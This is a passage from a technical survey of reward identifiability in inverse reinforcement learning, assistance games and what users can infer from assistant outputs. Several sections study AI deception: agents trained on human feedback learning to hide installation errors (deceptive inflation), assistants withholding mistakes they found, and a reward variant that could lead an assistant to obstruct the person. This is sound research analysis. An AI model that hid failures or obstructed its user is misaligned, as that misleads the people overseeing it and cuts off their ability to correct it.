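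Cao and colleagues proved a general result for a person who maximizes her reward plus a bonus for varying her choices, which also makes her choices exponential in value. The assistant observes her under two discount rates, γ and γ̃, or two transition rules, T and T̃, while her reward stays the same. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the equations

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, u) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, u) w̃(s′), for every state s and input u,

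with sums over the next states s′, hold only when w or w̃ is constant. Each side is a change in reward that shaping could hide in one of the two environments. The condition therefore means that nothing except a constant can hide in both. In the drafting example, any two different discount rates satisfy it.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns this into an easily checked condition on the rank of a matrix and shows that the condition is necessary and sufficient. Cao and colleagues add that a known deadline can replace the second environment, because a person plans differently as the deadline approaches. This works only if the assistant knows how much she values the final state and her actions can produce enough different mixtures of states.

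Nobody can set a person's discount rate, so a change of environment is the more practical of these options. The assistant still has to know her discount rate to interpret what she does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy problem with two demonstrators whose discount rates the learner doesn't know. For every pair of rates the researchers tried, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, explained the behavior perfectly. About 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks, so a reward function can be wrong even when it is the only one that fits the behavior for the assumed rates.

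### When the choice rule is unknown

The preferences an assistant can identify also depend on its model of how people choose. People might judge a stretch of behavior by its total reward or by how far it fell short of the best available. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites a finding that the second model has better identifiability properties.

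Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an assistant that knows nothing about how people choose. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behavior p(R). The assistant sees the behavior and has to infer both p and R. Any reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces whatever the person did.

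A less contrived and more worrying alternative reverses both the preferences and the planner. A person who wants brief letters and chooses well behaves exactly like a person who wants detailed letters and reliably chooses what she likes least. Formally, for any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R). In the Boltzmann rule, this changes the signs of both β and V, which leaves their product unchanged. We exclude the second person only by assuming that β is at least zero. Observing the person in more environments wouldn't help, because the two people behave alike in all of them.

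Differences in belief can hide differences in preference in much the same way. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she'll win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two rewards are opposites. Watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards would help us tell them apart only if we assumed that she was trying to get what she wants.

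The simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Negating both takes very little extra code, so the true pair and its negative are about equally simple. Some absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible. For example, the reward could be 1 for whatever the person does, and the planner could choose the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair requires little more than a description of the person's behaviour, which any explanation has to reproduce. A sensible account also has to include the person's biases, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

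The argument about the negative pair is the stronger of the two. Both assume a programming language in which basic operations are short, but the claim that a sensible account must be much more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. If the conjecture is right, the practical consequences are serious, because an assistant that can't rule out any reward function risks a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss, whatever policy it follows.

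They propose adding normative assumptions, which are claims about people's wants or rationality that behavior alone can't establish. People must share some of these, since they often agree about what someone else wants. Even a weak assumption can help a good deal. If we assume that a person would rather keep her work than lose it, we can reject every reward function that ranks those outcomes the other way, including the exact negative of the true one. An absurd function that rewards her for doing whatever she does may still fit her behavior, so we would need further assumptions to exclude it.

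Partial knowledge of the planner also narrows down which preferences fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite researchers who model a particular bias, such as short-sighted planning, and infer it together with the preference. They also mention a method that starts from the Boltzmann rule and adjusts the planner to fit a systematically irrational agent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still learning, and replaces the assumption that she is always close to optimal with a weaker one.

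All of these methods assume that a roughly correct choice rule leads to a roughly correct preference. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far behavior can depart from each standard model before the inference fails. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a method that assumes perfect choices tolerates no departure, while one that assumes the Boltzmann rule tolerates several kinds. For instance, an assistant that gets β wrong infers a rescaled reward but still finds the same actions best.

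Other small mistakes can have much larger effects. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very mild error in the choice rule can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. In the drafting example, suppose the person who wants short drafts has a discount rate of 0.89, but the assistant assumes 0.90. Every reward function of the form R + 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) then fits her behavior. At her real discount rate, only 0.89Φ(s′) cancels, leaving 0.01Φ(s′).

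If Φ is −200 for short drafts and 0 for long ones, the leftover is −2 for every turn that ends with a short draft, which outweighs her true reward of 1. An assistant that later used this reward function with the correct discount rate would keep her drafts long. The assistant would avoid the problem if it happened to favor reward functions with small numbers, but her behavior doesn't rule out this one with large numbers.

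### When a person judges what she thinks happened

The results on comparisons assume that people can see what they are comparing, but someone who rates an AI agent's work may see only a log of it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person who judges what they believe happened rather than what did.

Let z be a whole sequence of states and G(z) its return, the total reward it earns. The person sees only a sequence of observations o. The belief matrix B has a row for every o and a column for every z, and each entry B(z | o) is the probability she gives to z after seeing o. She values o at the average return of what may have happened,

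(B·G)(o) = Σ B(z | o) G(z), summed over every z,

and she chooses between two logs by applying the Boltzmann rule to these averages. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback treats her choice as a judgment of z itself. If the state fully determines what she sees, then with unlimited data it learns how good each sequence looks to her, and it trains the assistant to look good.

In the main example, an assistant has installed graphics drivers and can now try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The assistant can also suppress error messages. If the log mentions only the drivers, the person reading it can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or tried to install CUDA and hid the failure. Suppose she thinks these two possibilities are equally likely and values a hidden failure at 1 less than an open one.

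| What the assistant does next | True return | Return she expects from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA successfully | 11 | 11 |
| Fails and shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| Fails and hides the error | −5 | −2 |

If the installation works half the time, an open attempt is worth 3.5 on average and also looks worth 3.5. An attempt with errors suppressed is worth 3 but looks worth 4.5, so training favors it. In general, a log that mentions only the drivers looks worth 1 − p(5 + r), where p is the probability she assigns to it concealing a failure and r is the extra penalty for hiding one. This is more than a visible failure looks worth whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, training favors concealment unless p exceeds about 83%.

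Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for a trained policy that, compared with the truly best policy, looks better to the person and makes her overestimate its results by more on average. They use the term overjustification for a policy that reduces her underestimates but earns a lower true return. For example, an assistant might put more effort into proving that it did the work than the proof is worth.

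Their second example can produce either failure. After installing Python, the assistant may install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The log doesn't mention a successful NumPy installation unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which the person dislikes. Suppose installation works half the time and detailed logging lowers the outcome's value to her by 1. If she is more than 30% confident that NumPy is installed when the log doesn't mention it, training favors skipping the installation, because that produces the same log with no risk of a visible error. If she is less confident, training favors installing with detailed logging. The best policy is to install NumPy with ordinary logging, but training doesn't favor it in either case.

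Lang and colleagues proved that this pattern is general when the state fully determines what she sees. Any policy that looks best to her but isn't truly best will show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly best policy that doesn't look best to her.

An assistant that knew B could only partly correct for her beliefs. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, a return of 11 for each gives the same average as a return of 1 without suppression and 21 with it. Under the second pair of returns, the assistant should suppress errors, and no comparison of logs can rule that pair out.

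The general theorem is that her choices determine G up to a constant and any element of ker B ∩ im Γ. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to G that averages to zero whatever she sees. Γ adds up state rewards into returns, so its image, im Γ, contains every change to G that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping because it can change which policy is best. In the NumPy example, the two sets share only the zero change, so known beliefs and enough comparisons determine the return.

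In a test with simulated people, standard training missed the best policy in all four settings. Training with the correct B found it in three, although the theory predicted leftover ambiguity in one of those three and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also proved that small errors in B cause only small errors in G if there is no ambiguity. A larger practical problem is that people don't hold probabilities over every possible sequence of computer states, so B may not exist.

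### Describing beliefs by features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace sequences of states with features, the properties a person cares about. Each feature has a weight, and the return is the weighted sum of the true amounts of the features. The person applies the same weights to the amounts she believes are there. If the assistant knows both the true and the believed amounts, it only has to find the weights.

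They illustrate this with stories for a child called Alice. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Four stories contain them in the amounts (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 0, 2), and Alice values the stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. Only the weights −2, 2, 1 and −1 fit these values, so she likes unusual storytelling and a bit of fear, and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons. The main theory assumes that Alice can put a number on each story, though real feedback is rarely this direct. An appendix extends the theory to choices between stories.

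The ambiguity disappears if the lists of features she believes she has seen can be scaled and added to give the true list for every possible behavior. Lang and Forré call such a model complete. In another of their examples, which fails this condition, a reviewer rates four pieces of code and sees no flaws in any of them, though one has a security flaw. Her ratings put no limit on the weight for flaws, so even a return function that rewards flaws fits perfectly. Adding a fifth piece with a flaw that she does notice settles the weight, even though she still misses the first flaw, as long as the assistant knows that she missed it.

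In practice, an assistant won't know a reviewer's exact features and beliefs. Lang and Forré show that it can use a substitute model that "covers" the true one, meaning that for every set of weights she might have, the substitute can reproduce both her judgments and the true return. If the substitute is also complete, the inferred return is correct. A substitute always has at least as much ambiguity as the true model, so making it complete may take more varied feedback. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model as a starting point for experiments.

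### Choosing situations that reveal more

An assistant can also look for situations in which different preferences would make a person act differently. In Amin and Singh (2016), *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses the environments in which it observes the person. If it can try any transition rule, it can recover the reward as fully as theory allows with a logarithmic number of experiments. If it must choose from a fixed list of environments, a greedy choice at each step comes close to the best possible plan.

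In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the assistant creates the environment through its own actions. It commits to a policy at the start of each episode, and the person sees that policy before choosing hers. In one experiment, they steer a cart together through a 7-by-7 grid to collect three rewards, and only the person knows where the rewards are. The assistant unlocks two doors on each step, so its policy amounts to a maze, and the person's route through it is evidence about the rewards.

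If the human responds perfectly and the assistant can create any transition rule, a single well-chosen assistant policy is provably enough to identify the reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. The right policy depends on the reward, which the assistant doesn't know, but the assistant can use the result to check a guess about the reward within one episode.

Full control over the transition rule is a strong assumption, but the experiments suggest that less control is enough. When the simulated people responded perfectly, the assistant did much better after only a few episodes than a method that had seen one environment. When they followed the Boltzmann rule instead, observing more routes through the same maze improved the estimate, but observing routes through new mazes improved it much more.

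In all these experiments, the person knows the assistant's policy before she acts. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave for future work the case in which she sees only the assistant's actions. That case is closer to how people use a chatbot.

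## Assistance games: acting well while the preference is unknown

An assistant usually has to act before it knows what the person wants, and some of her preferences may never show in her behavior. In an assistance game, the assistant aims to get good results for her, and it learns about θ only as far as doing so helps.

### The definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define their version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as a game with these parts:

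- a set S of world states, which both players see
- a set of inputs for the person and a set of actions for the assistant
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, u, a)
- a set Θ of possible preferences, and a reward function R(s, u, a; θ) that both players share
- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ), which both players know
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1

The game begins with a draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. Only the person sees θ. On each turn, both see the state, act at the same time and then see what the other did. Both receive the reward R(s, u, a; θ), and the state changes according to T while θ stays the same. The value of a pair of policies is the expected total reward, discounted by γ for each turn of delay.

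The assistant earns this reward but doesn't see it. Its policy can depend only on the states and actions so far, so it has to judge from her behavior how well it is doing.

A robot that shares its owner's reward behaves differently from one that copies it. If the robot learns that its owner likes coffee in the morning, sharing her reward gives it a reason to bring her some, whereas copying her reward would lead it to try to get coffee for itself.

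### Why teaching and learning pay

Teaching and learning aren't part of the definition, but the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn. In the office example from earlier, p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The person moves first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The assistant then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends.

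If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. An assistant that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It will get no more evidence, and the reward is linear in θ, so it does best by acting as if θ were the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples.

That is fine for someone with θ = 0.1, but someone with θ = 0.49 values the two items almost equally and would rather have 50 of each. If she makes one of each on her own turn, she loses 0.02, but the assistant concludes that she values them about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. Her total rises from 46.92 to 51.

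In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). The lower limit is where the total from making only staples, 92(1 − θ), equals 51, and the upper limit is where the total from making only paperclips, 92θ, equals 51.

Nearly all of the average gain in this example comes from the assistant's learning, and teaching helps only the people near the middle. An assistant that ignored her would always make 50 of each, for an average total of 51.5. Learning from her ordinary choices raises the average to 69.0. If she also teaches, it rises to 69.27, and an assistant that knew θ from the start would reach 69.28.

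Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from the example that a learning system that assumes people demonstrate a task as well as they can gives them a reason to demonstrate it less well in order to teach the system. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do this.

### An experiment with teaching

They tested this with simulated people on a grid. For the first half of each game, the simulated person steered a robot from the middle of the map, and the learning algorithm received the moves as data. The robot then started again from a random square and steered itself. A square's reward depended on how close it was to each of 3 or 10 landmarks, and the hidden preference was a set of weights between −1 and 1, one per landmark. The robot inferred the weights with a standard method that assumes a noisy expert.

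The expert demonstrator took the path with the most reward. The teacher took the path τ that maximized

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) measures how much time the path spends near each landmark, φ_θ is what the robot would expect on average from someone with preference θ, and η sets how much reward the teacher gives up in order to teach. On a map with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the best spot was but little else. The teacher visited both areas, and the robot inferred a much more accurate map.

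Across 500 random preferences, the teacher's demonstrations did significantly better on all three measures, including how much reward the robot later missed. The researchers also varied how close to perfect the robot expected the demonstrator to be, which β sets in the Boltzmann rule. The robot missed the least reward at an intermediate setting. It learned nothing from the demonstrations if it expected random moves. When it expected perfection, many different preferences led to the same path, so the teacher could not show the robot which one was correct.

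Unlike real users, the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path. Milli and Dragan found that some users don't teach even when they have a reason to.

### Reducing two players to one

The user's best input depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the best interpretation depends on how the user chooses inputs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this circularity by using an earlier result from control theory.

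Suppose a coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ. On each turn, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule that specifies an input for every possible θ, such as "ask for cuts if you want brief letters, and otherwise accept the draft". The person applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator sees her input, updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, and issues the next instructions.

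The coordinator's problem is a one-player POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ). Every pair of policies in the game has a matching coordinator policy that earns the same total reward, so solving the POMDP also solves the game. The coordinator's belief about θ is the same as the assistant's, so the best policies need only the current state and that belief.

The reduction works well because only θ is private. In a general two-player problem, each player may have seen things the other hasn't, so the coordinator would have to track every history that either might have. Here, with 100 states and 20 preferences, the hidden state has 2,000 possible values, however long the game lasts.

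But the coordinator has far more options than either player. With ten inputs and 20 preferences, there are 10²⁰ rules it could give the person on each turn.

The best pair of policies also assumes that the two players agreed on everything before she learned θ, but in real life no one coordinates them. Suppose she has two unlabeled buttons. "Left means brief" and "left means detailed" work equally well as codes, but if each player picks a code by tossing a coin, they will disagree half the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem to future work.

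### The cost of an exact answer

When both players have private observations, finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard, as we saw. Even a game of one turn, in which the assistant replies to a single input, quickly becomes too large to solve by trying everything. The person's policy picks one of M_H inputs for each of N preferences, and the assistant's picks one of M_A actions for each input. The number of pairs is therefore

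M_H^N · M_A^(M_H)

With 20 preferences and ten actions each, there are 10²⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10³⁰ pairs. A computer checking a billion pairs a second would need about 30 trillion years.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that a later method exponentially reduced the computation needed for exact solutions, but they still take too long to compute while a person waits. The paper's own solution is fast but applies only to games in which one step of teaching is enough. For larger games, researchers have either fixed the person's policy and solved for the assistant's, or accepted a pair of policies that is provably not too far from the best.

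### A building assistant in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* takes the first approach. In its game, a person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint, and the two can communicate only by building. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies of assistance games. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

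Once the researchers fixed a model of the person, the assistant's problem became a POMDP. They first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the reward alone, but the best of many variants built only 7% of the house. The shared reward depends on the person's moves as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the house often loses a point. Most of the assistant's changes early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

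That variant rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

Their new algorithm separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know the rules for scoring and for what happens next, but here both depend on the hidden goal. So the new network also predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. The search tries out an action, draws the person's move from the prediction, and estimates the reward of that turn as

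R̂ = Σ R(s, u, a; θ) p̂(θ | h′), summed over every goal θ

where p̂ is the network's prediction and h′ is the history including the simulated turn. For a single block that has probability p of being correct, the immediate reward is 2p − 1. At 80% certainty this is 0.6, and at 40% it is −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait for more evidence.

The real goal and the person's real moves are available in the simulator during training, so the network can learn from its prediction errors as well as from the reward. With a model of the person that imitates human players, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the pair finished 80% of it while the simulated person took 158 block actions. Working alone, the simulated person finished 71% and took 200 block actions. Turning off the search after training made no difference. Removing the network's memory eliminated the benefit, as we would expect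 when earlier moves are evidence about the goal.

The choice of model for the person mattered a good deal. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models with their moves. Two models assumed that people maximize reward, one of them roughly following the Boltzmann rule. Both predicted real moves badly and built far too fast. After five minutes of building alone, the Boltzmann-like model had finished 96% of the house, while real people had finished 42%. Pure imitation predicted moves well but had finished only 17%. A mixture of imitation and search reached 44% and predicted moves nearly as well. Models of this kind also produced the best assistants, while the reward-maximizing models produced the worst.

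The researchers then compared three ways of training an assistant, using the mixed model to simulate the person. The first assistant predicts the builder's next action and takes it when confident, much like code autocompletion. The second starts from the same predictions and learns to imitate an experienced human helper.

| Assistant | House finished | Block actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
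|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's moves | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Finally, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with the game-trained assistant and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated the game-trained assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitating one and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with the game-trained assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

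These results are good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant when the number of possible goals is enormous. They don't show that it beats reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the researchers didn't run that comparison. The researchers thought people would find it too hard to rate single moves, more than half of which are just steps in some direction. The hidden preference was also an exact blueprint that participants could look at while they worked, and few people have such an exact idea of what they want from a chatbot.

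### Learning to cooperate by repeated play

The Minecraft assistant trained against a fixed model of the person. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and their coauthors study what happens when both players have to learn how to work together. Their game has T rounds, and the person's preference θₜ can differ from round to round. In each round, the person sees θₜ and chooses an input, the assistant sees the input and responds, and both see a reward between 0 and 1.

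They measure success by assistance regret, the gap between what the pair earned and a share α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

Regret = α · max Σ r(π, σ; θₜ) − Σ r(πₜ, σₜ; θₜ)

Here r(π, σ; θ) is the reward when the person follows policy π, the assistant follows σ and the preference is θ. The sums run over all T rounds, and the maximum is over all pairs (π, σ). The person and assistant used policies πₜ and σₜ in round t. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average gap per round shrinks toward zero.

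The paper gives efficient algorithms that achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would have earned 0.9 a round, the average reward eventually reaches at least about 0.57.

The factor of 1 − 1/e comes from diminishing returns. Suppose the person has three buttons and the assistant has many letter templates. The assistant's policy attaches one template to each button, and she presses the button whose letter she likes best, so choosing the policy means choosing which three letters to offer. A new letter adds less to a larger menu because it helps only when she likes it better than every letter already there. Functions with diminishing returns like these are called submodular, and known algorithms can efficiently get within that factor of their maximum.

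No efficient algorithm is likely to do better. Suppose each template either satisfies a preference or doesn't. Finding the best menu for k buttons is then the maximum coverage problem, in which we choose k sets that together contain as many elements as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some k sets cover everything from cases where no k sets cover much more than 63%. An efficient learner with a better factor could distinguish them. We would let it play the matching game with randomly drawn preferences, then check whether any pair of policies it used covered clearly more than 63%. This test would never wrongly report that some k sets cover everything, and when some do, it would detect this with a fixed probability. Every problem in NP would then have a fast randomized algorithm (RP = NP), which most computer scientists think is false. This limit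 applies to the worst case, and an assistant whose users have simpler preferences could do better.

The person runs a planning algorithm that uses her past preferences to pick policies for both players, and she follows her half of the plan. The assistant has no access to the plan, so it runs a separate learning routine for each input to find which response gives the highest reward. The total regret is at most the planner's regret plus the loss incurred while the assistant adjusts to each change of plan. The planner should therefore change the plan rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly.

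With these algorithms, regret grows as T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. If the two agree on a codebook beforehand, it grows only as T^(1/2), and no algorithm can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. When the plan changes, she uses the codebook to spell out the assistant's new policy in a string of inputs, and the assistant can follow it without experimenting. With ten inputs and ten responses, a string of ten inputs is enough to name any of the 10¹⁰ policies.

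If we ignore everything except T, the average gap after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 at the slower rate and 0.01 at the faster one. But the bounds also grow with the number of inputs and actions. With ten of each and the unstated constants set to 1, the first bound takes about 10¹⁵ rounds to improve on the trivial bound, which holds even if the pair earns nothing. The second takes about 8 billion. The paper acknowledges that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary. These results show how learning scales, but they can't yet be used to estimate how many conversations a real assistant would need.

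### What the guarantees assume

The largest difference from the 2016 game is that the assistant sees the reward after every round. It would know exactly how much the person valued each letter, though not how much she would have valued a different one. Seeing the reward removes much of the difficulty of a hidden preference. A chatbot doesn't see the reward, and even a thumbs-up is just another input it has to interpret.

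The guarantee also requires the person to follow her algorithm, but people don't use submodular optimization to plan both sides of a conversation before pressing a button. The assistant's algorithm would still learn to respond well to someone with fixed habits, but her habits might not reveal much about what she wants. If she pressed the same button whatever she wanted, the assistant could do no better than send the letter that is best on average.

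The paper tests its remaining assumption, that the sequence of preferences can be anything but is fixed before play begins. If the preferences can respond to earlier rounds, there are games in which regret grows in proportion to T whatever the players do. The proof uses a game in which the assistant has to name the person's preference and there is one more preference than there are inputs. The two players choose their policies separately, so on every round there is some preference that they will communicate correctly at most half the time. An opponent who has watched them play can always pick that preference.

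With ten inputs, the pair then earns at most 0.5 a round on average, while the best fixed pair would have earned at least 10/11. The guarantee fails because 63% of 10/11 is about 0.57. Real preferences don't change in order to defeat the assistant, and milder changes may be manageable. But preferences that respond to the assistant are common enough to make this assumption a serious restriction.

### Assistance or reward learning first

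The usual alternative is to learn a reward function from people's feedback and then train the assistant to maximize it. Its weakness is that the assistant learns nothing more about what people want once it starts acting.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) argues that an assistant that learns while it helps can reduce the uncertainty that affects its decisions. Suppose a person writes ten kinds of letter and has a preferred length for each, which the assistant has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. A letter of the right length scores 1, any other scores 0, and each question she answers subtracts 0.1. This month she needs two kinds. An assistant that asks about all ten in advance scores 2 − 1 = 1, the same as one that never asks scores on average. One that asks only when a letter comes up scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8.

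The assistant can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking. If it is 73% sure that she wants a brief letter, a truthful answer raises the expected value by 0.27, which is more than the penalty for asking. At 95% the gain is 0.05, which is less than the penalty, so it should write the letter. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a language model on this tradeoff. The model can answer, ask a question, or cover several interpretations at once. Its reward goes up with accuracy and down with the number of turns and the length of the answer, so asking is better than answering directly when the expected gain in accuracy is larger than the penalty for asking.

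*AssistanceZero* makes a similar argument against reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method usually rewards single responses that people rate highly, which discourages the assistant from asking questions or hedging. It can also reward deception, as in the CUDA example. In an assistance game, the score depends on the true θ, so deceiving the person does not raise it.

This last advantage depends on someone knowing θ during training. In Minecraft, the simulator has the blueprint. For chatbots, the researchers suggest collecting written descriptions of tasks, having one language model play a user with a given task, and having another judge whether the assistant completed it. If the task is to write code, the judge could run tests that the simulated user can't see, so the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs that the user would never notice. For most other tasks, the judge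 might also miss things, and the written description would have to include everything the person cares about. The difficulty of specifying a reward therefore remains in the choice of tasks, the judge and the model of the user.

The assistant's model of the user is often criticized. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that an assistant with a slightly wrong reward function can do real harm, and proposes an assistant that instead tries to increase the person's influence over what happens. The warning applies at least as much to assistants that learn the reward first and then act on it, because they can't correct a mistake once they have stopped learning. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats conversations with a language model as assistance games, and deliberately gives the assistant a model of the user that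 differs from the users it meets in tests. This is a fairer test than letting the assistant plan with a perfect model, though the users are still simulated.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tests the case of a person who is still learning her own θ. In simulations, an assistant that took her learning into account improved results for all four imperfect learning strategies tested. An assistant that assumed she already knew her preferences and only made random mistakes could leave her worse off than with no assistant.

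One of the researchers behind that study has since become skeptical of assistance games. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* observes that by 2022 the field had settled on training a reward model and optimizing against it, without having a person act alongside the AI or modeling that person's uncertainty about what she wants. It concludes that assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. The Minecraft results weaken the first objection, but only for a small world with a precise goal.

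The theory describes an assistant that keeps a belief about θ and acts on it, but deep learning may not produce one. Training produces a network that behaves well in the games it has played, and many different networks would do so. Some might represent their uncertainty about the person's preferences, while others might have learned habits that happen to work, such as asking one question and then going ahead. Both kinds could score the same in training but act differently with a user whose preferences are unlike any in the training data.

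## What the person can infer from the outputs

Like the assistant, the person has to make inferences. She has to work out what happened out of her sight, and what she can conclude about that from an output depends on the assistant's policy.

Suppose half of her letters contain a factual mistake, and she asks an assistant to check them. One assistant reports every mistake. Another finds every mistake but keeps quiet about half of them. If the candid assistant reports nothing, the letter has no mistakes. If the other one reports nothing, the probability of a mistake is

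0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

She gets the same message in both cases, but it should leave her with different beliefs.

### When her beliefs are calibrated

A person's beliefs are calibrated if the things she considers 70% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time, and so on for every other percentage. Emmons and colleagues prove that she can form calibrated beliefs about the state if the assistant follows a fixed policy and she knows both that policy and the rest of the game. Their proof treats the assistant as part of her environment. The hidden state then includes the full sequence of world states, everything the assistant has observed and its latest action, and she updates her belief as she would in any POMDP. If the assistant changes its policy between games, she needs to know its initial policy and the rule by which it changes.

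A person who doesn't know the assistant's policy can still draw calibrated conclusions from its outputs if her prior over policies is calibrated. Suppose the two letter-checking assistants are equally common and she doesn't know which one she has. If the assistant reports no mistakes, she should assign a 20% probability to the letter containing one. That figure is correct on average across assistants, but too high for the candid one and too low for the other.

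All of this holds even if the assistant hides things from the person. Hiding things makes her less certain, but she can allow for it if she knows how often the assistant does it. This is why Emmons and colleagues call it "interference" rather than deception. In the earlier CUDA example, the person reading the log could have assigned any probability p to its concealing a failure. If she had known the assistant's policy, she could have calculated the correct p.

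The propositions require knowledge that most users don't have. Nobody can read a language model's policy from its weights, and users rarely know how a company will update the model. Even with that knowledge, there are soon too many possible histories for a person to consider.

### What counts as hiding information

To define interference, we need a way to compare signals. Let P(· | s) and P̂(· | s) be the distributions of two signals when the state is s. P̂ is at most as informative as P if there is a random function F such that, in every state s, applying F to a draw from P(· | s) gives a draw from P̂(· | s). Someone who has a draw from P(· | s) can then produce a draw from P̂(· | s) without knowing the state. F is usually called a garbling.

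A person can turn an exact word count into "short" or "long", but she can't recover the count from the label. The label is a garbling of the count. A garbling can also add noise. If a fact-checker is right 90% of the time, reversing its verdict at random one time in eight gives a verdict that is right 80% of the time. Some signals, such as a word count and a description of a letter's tone, can't be ranked by how informative they are, because each contains something that the other lacks.

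An action by the assistant is observation-interfering if another action would, whatever the person did, have had the same effect on the next state and the same immediate reward but given her a more informative observation. Requiring the same effect and reward excludes cases in which informing her has a drawback, as with the detailed logging she disliked.

A person deciding alone is never worse off with a more informative signal, because she could always garble it herself and act as she would have on the less informative one. Emmons and colleagues extend this argument to an assistant with no private information, meaning that its observations can be deduced from hers. In that case, there is at least one optimal pair of policies in which the assistant takes no interfering actions.

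In their example, logging is off by default, and the assistant can install CUDA with or without turning it on. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she shouldn't run it. With a log, she can run it only when the installation has worked, which raises the average to 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, whereas in the earlier example, training on her feedback favored hiding errors.

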